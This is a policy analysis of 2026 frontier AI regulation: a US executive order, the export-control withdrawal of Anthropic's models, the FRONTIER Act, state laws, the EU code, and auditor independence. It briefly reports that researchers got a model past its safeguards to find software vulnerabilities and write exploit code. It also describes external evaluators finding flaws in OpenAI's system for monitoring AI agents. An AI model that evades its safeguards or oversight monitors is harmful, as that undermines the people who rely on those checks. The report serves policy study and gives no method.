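Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after cancelling the signing of an earlier version. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, sets the capability threshold. Developers may give the government access to a model above that threshold for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

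The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model whose only danger was its knowledge of pathogens. The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing or clearance. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute authorizing it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

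#### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

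Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic said every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, and that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cites a single source for another explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government never raised this. The order was not public, so outsiders had no good way to tell which account was right.

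The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Commerce allowed approved US organisations to use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks and to disclose malicious use. It also promised to work with the government on how it releases future models, which went well beyond the flaw that had prompted the order. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

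The legal basis was also doubtful. Export controls usually govern the transfer of a product or a file to someone abroad. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that a model can stay on American servers while people all over the world use it, so it is unclear what is being exported. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that export law was a strained fit. Hoefer worries that each such decision becomes a precedent, and that several precedents together can work like a rule that nobody had a chance to comment on.

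#### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, the government's first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI complied the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 partners had access initially and that the government approved each customer. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* to making this process the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. Conner regards the two episodes as a licensing system in practice, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

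Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, could say what a developer had to show to get approval. He argued that without a standard, officials would refuse every request for a general release. They said yes to OpenAI within two weeks, so his prediction was too strong. But OpenAI had no public standard to prepare for, and the next company would not have one either. Delay is also expensive because, as Ball notes, developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on the market.

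The administration finished its testing framework by early August, then told a handful of companies that it would not publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Firms outside that group might not volunteer for reviews they know little about. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor a developer has to disclose the results of a review, or even whether one took place. In November the administration withheld key documents about the framework from the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

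Governments have good reason to keep some of this secret, since developers could train a model to pass published tests. The Atlantic Council accepts that some technical details may need to stay classified, but wants the government to publish which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Keeping these criteria secret weakens the case for governments writing the standards, because voters cannot hold officials to account for accepting a level of risk that was never disclosed.

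### State laws that leave the content to companies

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach. It requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework describing the thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic capabilities and what it does to reduce the risk (*California Business and Professions Code* § 22757.12). A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation (§ 22757.15).

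The law therefore makes a voluntary promise enforceable. It defines catastrophic risk by casualties and property damage, much as the FRONTIER Act would. But it sets no maximum probability for such an event, so each developer still makes the main value judgement, which is how much risk to accept. The penalty is small for companies of this size. ARI's blueprint, for comparison, would cover only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training.

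New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same pattern. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer the same models nationwide. A weakness in the laws' shared design therefore affects people in every state.

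Illinois requires outside audits, which California and New York do not. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its audit requirement a significant step beyond the other two states. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the annual audits start only in January 2028. The auditor may see unredacted versions of the documents that a developer publishes, and must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Developers must publish a high-level summary within 30 days. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Frontier AI auditing has no settled standards yet, so the first auditors will have a lot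 of freedom to decide what a proper audit involves.

The most detailed defence of this approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policies if they regulate early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own safety practices, while requiring them to disclose the evidence and empowering public bodies to verify it. Later laws can then draw on what the state has learned.

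This is a good argument for starting with SB 53 but a weaker one for stopping there, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues agree that the law should not be the last step. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

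SB 53 may also produce less useful evidence than its supporters hope. If each developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests, two companies can both report that a model is below their threshold without having measured the same thing. The state could make the disclosures easier to compare by asking for a few common measurements, without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### The European code of practice

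The EU's AI Act is a binding law that leaves much of the technical detail to a separate code. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. California's law sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 (DLA Piper, 2025). The choice depends partly on values, because a lower threshold catches more of the dangerous models but also burdens more harmless ones. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls compute a screen and "not a definition of risk", since further training can change what a model can do without taking it over the threshold.

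Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can meet these duties. Independent experts led the drafting, which took a little over nine months and involved about 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still meet the duties and show the European Commission in some other way that it complies.

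The code requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to testing by their own staff. It makes exceptions if the developer can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, the developer must take the added uncertainty into account when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but it also means that the shortage weakens the requirement.

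The code does not fix an acceptable level of risk either. Each developer defines its own risk tiers and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Unlike in California, a public body can then reject that value judgement. The Commission's AI Office can ask for more evidence and conclude that the developer has not met its legal duty, though doing so takes expertise and political will.

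The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to judge how strictly it will use them.

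### A regulator that sets a minimum and examines developers itself

ARI's blueprint would give developers less say over safety standards than the state laws or the EU code do. ARI objects that the state laws require a safety framework without guaranteeing that it is adequate. Under its plan, developers would still write their own frameworks, but each would have to meet minimum federal standards covering weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model. The standards would also apply to models that companies use only internally, since a model can become dangerous before the public has access to it.

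The regulator would draw on industry practice, CAISI's technical analysis and independent research when updating the standards, but would not have to adopt what most companies already do. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator might then require it of every developer. This would spread good practice, but it could also discourage companies from revealing costly safeguards that they don't want to be required to keep.

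Government would do all the examining at first, because ARI sees no healthy market of private verifiers. One team would test models, and another would continuously examine each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Both are necessary because testing can reveal that a developer did nothing when its model crossed a threshold, and inspections can reveal that the developer never ran a test.

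The plan answers some of the objections to the June order. Its criteria would be public, courts would review emergency orders, and the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. But it would still concentrate a lot of power in the regulator. If the regulator and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI's default would be to halt further development or deployment until they settled the dispute. A regulator that wanted to hurt a company could start such a dispute, and even a brief halt can be costly. The prompt court review that ARI provides for emergency orders would be useful here too.

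Private verifiers could join later, in one area of risk at a time, once an official had certified that enough competent ones existed. A developer would then face two examinations in that area, one by the government and one by an accredited verifier of its choice. In a mature market, a second private verifier, assigned by the government, could take over most of the government's examinations. The government would keep doing some in every area so that it could check the verifiers' work and take over again if the market failed. ARI expects the government will eventually need this help because of the volume of work, but it designed the plan to work even if a private market never appears.

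## Private verifiers licensed by government

ARI would have government examine developers first and bring in private verifiers later. An older proposal relies on private firms from the start. In December 2019, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which government licenses private regulators and companies must buy their services. Hadfield and Clark (2026) updated the proposal in *Regulatory Markets*. Anthropic would be one of the customers, so Clark has an interest in how such a market works, although the idea is older than the company.

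### Two deficits

Hadfield and Clark think existing approaches to governing AI have two problems, one of which they call a technical deficit. Laws such as the EU's AI Act tell developers to assess and reduce risks, but legislators and officials struggle to turn those duties into measurable requirements. Governments hope standards bodies will supply the detail. However, ISO's standard for managing AI mostly requires a company to adopt its own AI policy, set objectives such as fairness, and document how it pursues them. The company still decides what fairness means and how to test for it.

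The other problem is a democratic deficit, which arises when governments leave such decisions to industry. Most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for companies that will use the standards, and the public has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 AI standards. They do not object to private standards where everyone wants the same thing. In 1836, for example, the Franklin Institute, a private body, produced safety standards for riverboat steam boilers, which everyone wanted to stop exploding. People disagree, however, about what counts as discrimination by an algorithm, and courts and legislatures normally settle such disagreements.

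A government can write precise technical rules. A Chinese standard, for example, requires a generative model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Nobody yet knows how these limits affect the models' quality and cost. Each developer also assembles its own bank of test questions, so it keeps some control over how hard the test is.

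### How the market would work

In a regulatory market, government first chooses an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private firms then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Every developer must sign a contract with a licensed firm, but can choose which one and switch later. Unlike an auditor, the firm writes many of the detailed technical requirements that it enforces. It also monitors the developer and may collect fines if government authorises it.

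Licensed firms would compete on cost and efficiency but not on the level of safety, since each must achieve the required outcome to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investors and engineers to regulation. Investors put billions into making AI more capable and very little into tools for overseeing it, and the two writers doubt that public employees have the incentives to invent those tools. A firm could hold licences in several countries. Each country would set its own outcomes, and a developer could choose a firm acceptable everywhere it sold its models, so governments would not need to agree on one set of rules.

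Their most detailed example concerns biological weapons:

1. Government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses.
2. A group of experts sets the condition for a licence. A firm's testing must justify high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks on a model would not make non-state actors better at producing listed toxins.
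3. The experts assess the first applicants and decide what counts as "high confidence".
4. They re-examine the licensed firms often, and replace the general principle with more specific requirements as the science improves.

A verifier can lose its licence if it fails the government's own checks. Officials might audit a random sample of its customers' banking transactions, or try to break into systems it has approved. They could attach conditions to the licence, suspend it or revoke it. But a verifier will take the threat seriously only if officials can recognise bad work and its customers can switch to another verifier.

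Frontier AI is a difficult market for private verifiers because it has so few developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition is hard to sustain where only two or three companies develop a type of AI. They also argue that government would find it easier to oversee five or ten private regulators than 1,000 companies. That argument is good for AI in hiring or banking but weak for frontier models, where there might be about as many verifiers as developers. The case for licensing private firms at the frontier therefore has to rest on their doing the work better or faster than government would.

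### The FRONTIER Act

The fullest attempt to write this arrangement into law is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It calls a licensed verifier an independent verification organization, or IVO. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Larger developers have more duties, with size measured by a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

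| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department |
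| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also retain an IVO for continuing assessment |

A company must meet both financial conditions to move up a tier, so a start-up that had spent $12 billion on a dangerous model but earned only $1 billion would not need an IVO.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its own safety framework. The IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's governance, monitoring and response to the risks it detects are good enough. ARI would keep that judgement inside government, but the bill would give it to a private firm.

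#### Getting and losing a licence

An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its benchmarks, its methods, how it would prescribe corrections and how it would keep up with new technology. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if, for example, the plan turned out to be misleading, the IVO's methods became obsolete or the IVO lost its independence.

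An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of the required level of safety, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer then failed to make. This rule is sensible because it gives an IVO a strong reason to tell a developer about problems, even though the developer is paying it.

#### From assessment to emergency order

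The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would examine the models the developer releases and how the developer uses its models internally. At least every six months it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days.

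These steps do not by themselves oblige the developer to make the corrections. The developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for denying the IVO access, failing to respond or misleading officials, but the bill sets no penalty for disagreeing with the IVO's advice. The bill calls for regulations on when corrective action is mandatory, which the Under Secretary could use to fill this gap. Until those regulations exist, the IVO would have to rely mainly on publicity and the attention of officials.

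If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary would then decide whether to issue an emergency order. An order could stop a developer from training the model, using it internally or releasing it, and would normally extend to modified versions. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

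The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. But except on constitutional grounds, a court could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A developer might therefore have to wait out all 45 days of a provisional order, which would be expensive if the order came soon after a launch.

The bill would compensate for this by making emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that reason, as they arguably did with Fable 5, though they might still use them if they gave a different reason, such as the danger of foreign access.

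Employees could be an important source of evidence for all of these checks, but the bill does little to protect them. The June discussion draft it grew out of contained industry-wide whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, points out that the bill kept none of them. An employee could report an incident to the Under Secretary confidentially, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them.

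### Who would write the standard

Everything an IVO does under the bill depends on what counts as an acceptable level of safety. Under the FRONTIER Act, anticipated benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. The natural way to apply this is to compare expected values. If each possible catastrophe *i* has probability *p_i* and harm *h_i*, and the expected benefit is *B*, the model passes when

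*B* > Σ *p_i h_i*

Suppose a model has an expected benefit of $50 billion and a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 100. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes easily. It would pass even if a cheap safeguard could reduce the chance of the attack to 0.1%, because the test only compares total benefits with total risk.

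Another IVO might think that 10,000 deaths in a single attack are much worse than 10,000 deaths in separate accidents, and multiply the harm by 100. The expected harm would then be $100 billion, and the model would fail even if the two IVOs agreed on every test result. The bill does not specify how heavily to weigh catastrophes, whether a developer's profits count as benefits, or whether to compare the model with having no AI or with the next-best model on the market. It also allows benefits to some people to outweigh deaths among others, so a very profitable model could be allowed more risk than a less profitable one.

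Congress would write the principle, and several other parties would help to fill these gaps. The developer would write its own framework and probably supply much of the evidence about benefits, which it has a strong incentive to overestimate. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and so would draft much of the working standard. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, and could reject an IVO's plan. If the Under Secretary lacked the staff to judge a plan on its merits, the IVOs would in practice set the standard.

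The vague test also undermines the argument for competition. Hadfield and Clark rely on government to set the required outcome so that private regulators can't compete by lowering it. If that outcome is that benefits must outweigh risks, an IVO can attract customers by estimating benefits optimistically, without openly breaking any rule. The condition in their biological weapons example is much narrower, because it specifies who the attackers are and what they are trying to make. The Under Secretary could issue similarly narrow conditions for each kind of catastrophe, and the licensing rules would be a good place for them.

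#### Freedman and Scholl on facts and politics

Supporters of licensed verifiers often say the division of labour keeps politics out of testing. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, claims that the model separates facts from political choices, but Scholl replies that it cannot.

Freedman's claim is strongest when the political choice comes first and is precise. If a legislature decides that a model must refuse 95% of requests on a fixed list, a verifier can count the refusals without judging whether 95% is the right number. Someone still has to decide which requests belong on the list.

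As the FRONTIER Act stands, Scholl is closer to the truth. To report that a developer had achieved acceptable mitigation, an IVO would have to decide how many expected deaths a given benefit justifies. Licensing would also be political in the ordinary sense, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who chooses the verifiers. An administration that wanted lenient assessments could license lenient firms. Expert panels would advise the Under Secretary on issuing and revoking licences but would not make the decisions.

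Government examiners would face the same value judgements, so replacing private verifiers with them would not solve the problem. Government has reason to make as many of those judgements as it can in public, before verifiers start work. Verifiers could also report their measurements separately from their conclusions, so that a reader who disagreed with an IVO about how to weigh a catastrophe could still use its estimate of the probability.

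### Models below the threshold

The bill's reach depends on the 10^26 threshold, which recent evidence suggests is too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic counts operations as the bill does, those models are not "frontier models" under the bill, however capable they are.

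Anthropic would probably still be covered, since a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a single model above the threshold. But the required safety framework would have to cover only the developer's frontier models, and the Secretary could issue emergency orders only against those models. A model just under the threshold would be exempt from both, even if it were more dangerous than one just over it. A company that never crossed the threshold would have no duties under the bill, even if it earned more than every other developer.

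The Under Secretary could not fix this. The FRONTIER Act says that the threshold should capture the models that present catastrophic risk, but it doesn't let the Under Secretary lower the threshold, only raise it. There is some logic to this limit, because training gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold could eventually cover small companies with ordinary products, and Congress may not want an agency to expand its own powers. But cheaper training can also mean that developers need fewer operations to build a dangerous model, and Anthropic's disclosure is evidence that this is already happening.

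Congress could lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, the level in both the EU's AI Act and Anthropic's June proposal. That would cover more of the right models, but the same problem would return as methods improved. It might be better to keep a computing threshold as a first screen and let the Under Secretary add any model that performs as well as those already covered. The revenue and spending conditions would continue to spare small companies the heaviest duties.

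### What certification does for a developer in court

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire verifiers. A state that prefers a voluntary scheme has to give developers a reason to join, and protection from lawsuits is an attractive one for the state to offer because it costs the state budget almost nothing.

California considered such an exchange in SB 813, a failed bill that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The original version would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models extra protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

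One form of this protection is a legal presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family would normally have to show that the developer was careless. If the developer was certified, they would also have to overcome the presumption, although they had no part in the assessment behind the certificate and might not be able to see most of it.

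Protecting certified developers could be fair if certification were demanding and recent. A developer that has paid for a thorough examination and made every correction deserves more credit than one that refused to be examined, and the prospect of protection could attract companies that would otherwise stay away. But the more protection a certificate gives, the more a developer gains by finding a lenient verifier. A certificate can also go out of date when the developer modifies the model or users find a new way around its safeguards. A state could reduce these problems by making certificates expire quickly and by withholding protection from developers that hid evidence from the verifier.

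Connecticut has taken the smaller step of a pilot. Officials can use a pilot to learn whether capable verifiers come forward, what they charge and whether developers want their services. Because catastrophes are rare with or without certification, officials will learn little about whether it prevents them. Officials could learn more by giving several verifiers the same model, with known flaws, and comparing what each one finds.

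The FRONTIER Act limits the liability of IVOs but gives developers no immunity. After a catastrophe, people could sue a licensed IVO that had assessed the model only over a death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, not over property damage. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed its legal duties and official guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

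Verifiers probably need some limit on liability. Their fees would be tiny compared with the cost of a catastrophe, and few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the bill would also protect an IVO that was merely careless. Hadfield and Clark point to a worrying precedent in the credit rating agencies, which failed before the 2008 financial crisis and had legal protection from liability for errors in their ratings but no formal government oversight.

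The comparison is not exact, because officials would oversee IVOs and could revoke their licences for bad work. Officials might hesitate if only two or three IVOs existed, since closing one could leave a developer without a verifier. The bill accounts for part of this problem by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. Congress could also make careless IVOs liable up to a fixed multiple of their fees, which would give them a financial reason to be careful without exposing them to ruinous losses.

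### The rewrite in Congress

The bill attracted strong support when it appeared. Trahan's office released comments, archived by Capitol Releases, in which Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", although he also saw flaws. Progress has since been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might combine the bill with others for a vote in December.

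Trahan has since begun to rewrite it. The July version would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It would displace Illinois' audit requirement, among others, but a voluntary scheme like SB 813 would probably survive because it imposes no obligations. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

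The change would limit the harm from the bill's weaknesses, because a state could pass something stricter if IVOs turned out to be lenient or the 10^26 threshold missed the most dangerous models. But the change would also reduce what the industry gets in return for accepting IVOs. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, told a panel on 1 December that the aim should be one consistent standard across all 50 states.

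It may also be hard to tell which laws are more protective, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raised. For example, Illinois requires an annual audit of every large developer, while the federal bill would add a much deeper assessment for only the very largest. A state law could be stronger for some companies and weaker for others. Congress could avoid years of litigation by naming an official to compare the laws one requirement at a time.

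Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. According to Politico, her new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help Trahan's version, but the president could still veto it.

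## What makes an auditor independent

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could license a verifier only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry. That is hard to establish because a developer can influence an auditor in several ways, and a safeguard against one often doesn't protect against the others. The developer may choose the auditor, pay it, be able to end the relationship or control what it publishes. The auditor's staff may also have friends at the developer or hope to work there.

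### Five kinds of dependence

Letting a developer choose its auditor can make the auditor less independent, even if a government pays the auditor a fixed fee, guarantees its contract for five years and lets it publish whatever it likes, and nobody on its staff knows anyone at the developer. A developer choosing from a list of ten approved firms will probably pick the one whose methods find the fewest problems. All ten firms can be honest and still differ in how hard they look for problems.

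Anthropic's arrangement with METR is fairly close to this case. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold none of its shares and take no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, and it cannot veto METR's findings. But Anthropic chose METR itself. METR is hardly lenient, since its August report on an incident at OpenAI caused widespread alarm, but a less careful developer could choose a less careful evaluator.

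Payment can weaken an auditor's independence even when a regulator picks the auditor and the developer cannot dismiss it. If the developer negotiates the fee with the auditor, the developer can refuse to pay for more than a superficial audit. An auditor that also sells consulting may be lenient in the hope of winning consulting work from the developer.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to come back. Developers mostly let evaluators in voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", according to an interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), who blamed this for short testing periods and limited access. After investigating the incident at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in,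 and that this had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They stood by their findings, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation.

A company can undermine an otherwise independent auditor by controlling what the auditor publishes. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher into OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI gave them deep access and received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers therefore could not judge whether the summary left out anything important. The evaluators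 said they expected more transparency in future.

Personal ties can bias even a public official whom the company cannot choose, pay or dismiss, and whose findings it cannot edit. The official may have lunch with the company's staff every day, or hope to work there later. Ties can also make an auditor too harsh. Someone who has campaigned against a company may not be impartial about it, even if the company has no control over them.

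### What a false pass is worth

An auditor that finds a serious problem can report it or pass the model anyway. If the auditor cares only about money, a false pass pays when

*q* × *V* > *d* × *P*

Here *q* is the chance that the auditor will lose its client if it reports honestly, and *V* is what that client is worth to it. The chance that someone discovers the false pass is *d*, and the penalty that follows is *P*.

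Suppose a client is worth $20 million to an auditor, and an honest report carries a 50% chance of losing that client. A false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered, and the penalty is $100 million. Honesty then costs the auditor $10 million on average (0.5 × $20 million), while a false pass costs it $5 million (0.05 × $100 million). The auditor does better by passing the model, even though the penalty is five times what the client is worth.

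Central assignment lowers *q*. If a public body decides which auditor examines which developer, an auditor no longer risks losing the client by reporting honestly, and the left-hand side falls from $10 million to zero. If the developer can object to an auditor, an honest report might still carry a 10% chance of losing the client. Honesty would then cost the auditor $2 million, which is still less than the $5 million expected penalty. With these figures, honesty pays as long as *q* is below 25%.

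A regulator could also raise the expected penalty on the right-hand side. If it re-examined a fifth of all audits and always recognised a false pass, *d* would rise to at least 20% and the expected penalty to at least $20 million. Larger fines are less reliable, because an auditor cannot lose more than it has. For a firm with $60 million in assets, a $500 million fine is in effect a $60 million fine, and a 5% chance of paying it is an expected penalty of only $3 million.

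This calculation leaves out conscience, which keeps many auditors honest when dishonesty would earn them more. It also leaves out reputation. Investors and the public may trust a strict auditor more, but other developers may avoid it, so it could lose several clients over one honest report. There are so few frontier developers that losing two or three of them could put a specialist firm out of business.

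### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, in which the researchers moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest in the old one. The details below come from *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre that Duflo directs.

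| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Fee | Negotiated and paid by the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool |
| Checks on the auditor | None | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Incentive payments in the second year |

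Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. Auditors who told the truth were unlikely to get hired, especially by the dirtiest plants. Nicholas Ryan, one of the researchers, says in J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to submit a false reading. The plants they examined also reduced their pollution. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator issued guidelines that require auditors to be assigned at random.

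Because the plants in each group differed only by chance, the trial is strong evidence that the old incentives caused much of the false reporting. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the trial doesn't show which reforms would work alone. Assigning auditors at random lowered *q*, repeat measurements raised *d*, and the bonuses rewarded accuracy directly. The auditors' fee also nearly doubled, which may have let them work more carefully.

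A pollution reading is also easier to check than most claims about AI. An engineer can return to the same chimney and measure again. A second evaluator can rerun a virology test, but has no comparable way to measure whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, so two evaluators could honestly disagree about that.

Gujarat's regulator also imposed strong penalties. In the year before the trial, almost 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off for some time, according to J-PAL. An honest report therefore gave a plant a good reason to clean up. The White House accord has no penalties, so assigning auditors under it might produce more honest reports without making developers any safer. There are also few evaluators, and choosing among them at random makes little difference if only two or three groups can do the work.

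### Credit ratings before 2008

The usual warning about auditors paid by their clients comes from finance. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl describes how banks bundled loans into securities and paid rating agencies to judge how safe those securities were. If someone at an agency thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, much as it would license IVOs. But Scholl argues that penalties took about a decade to arrive and never threatened an agency's survival, whereas an agency that turned away business would have lost market share at once.

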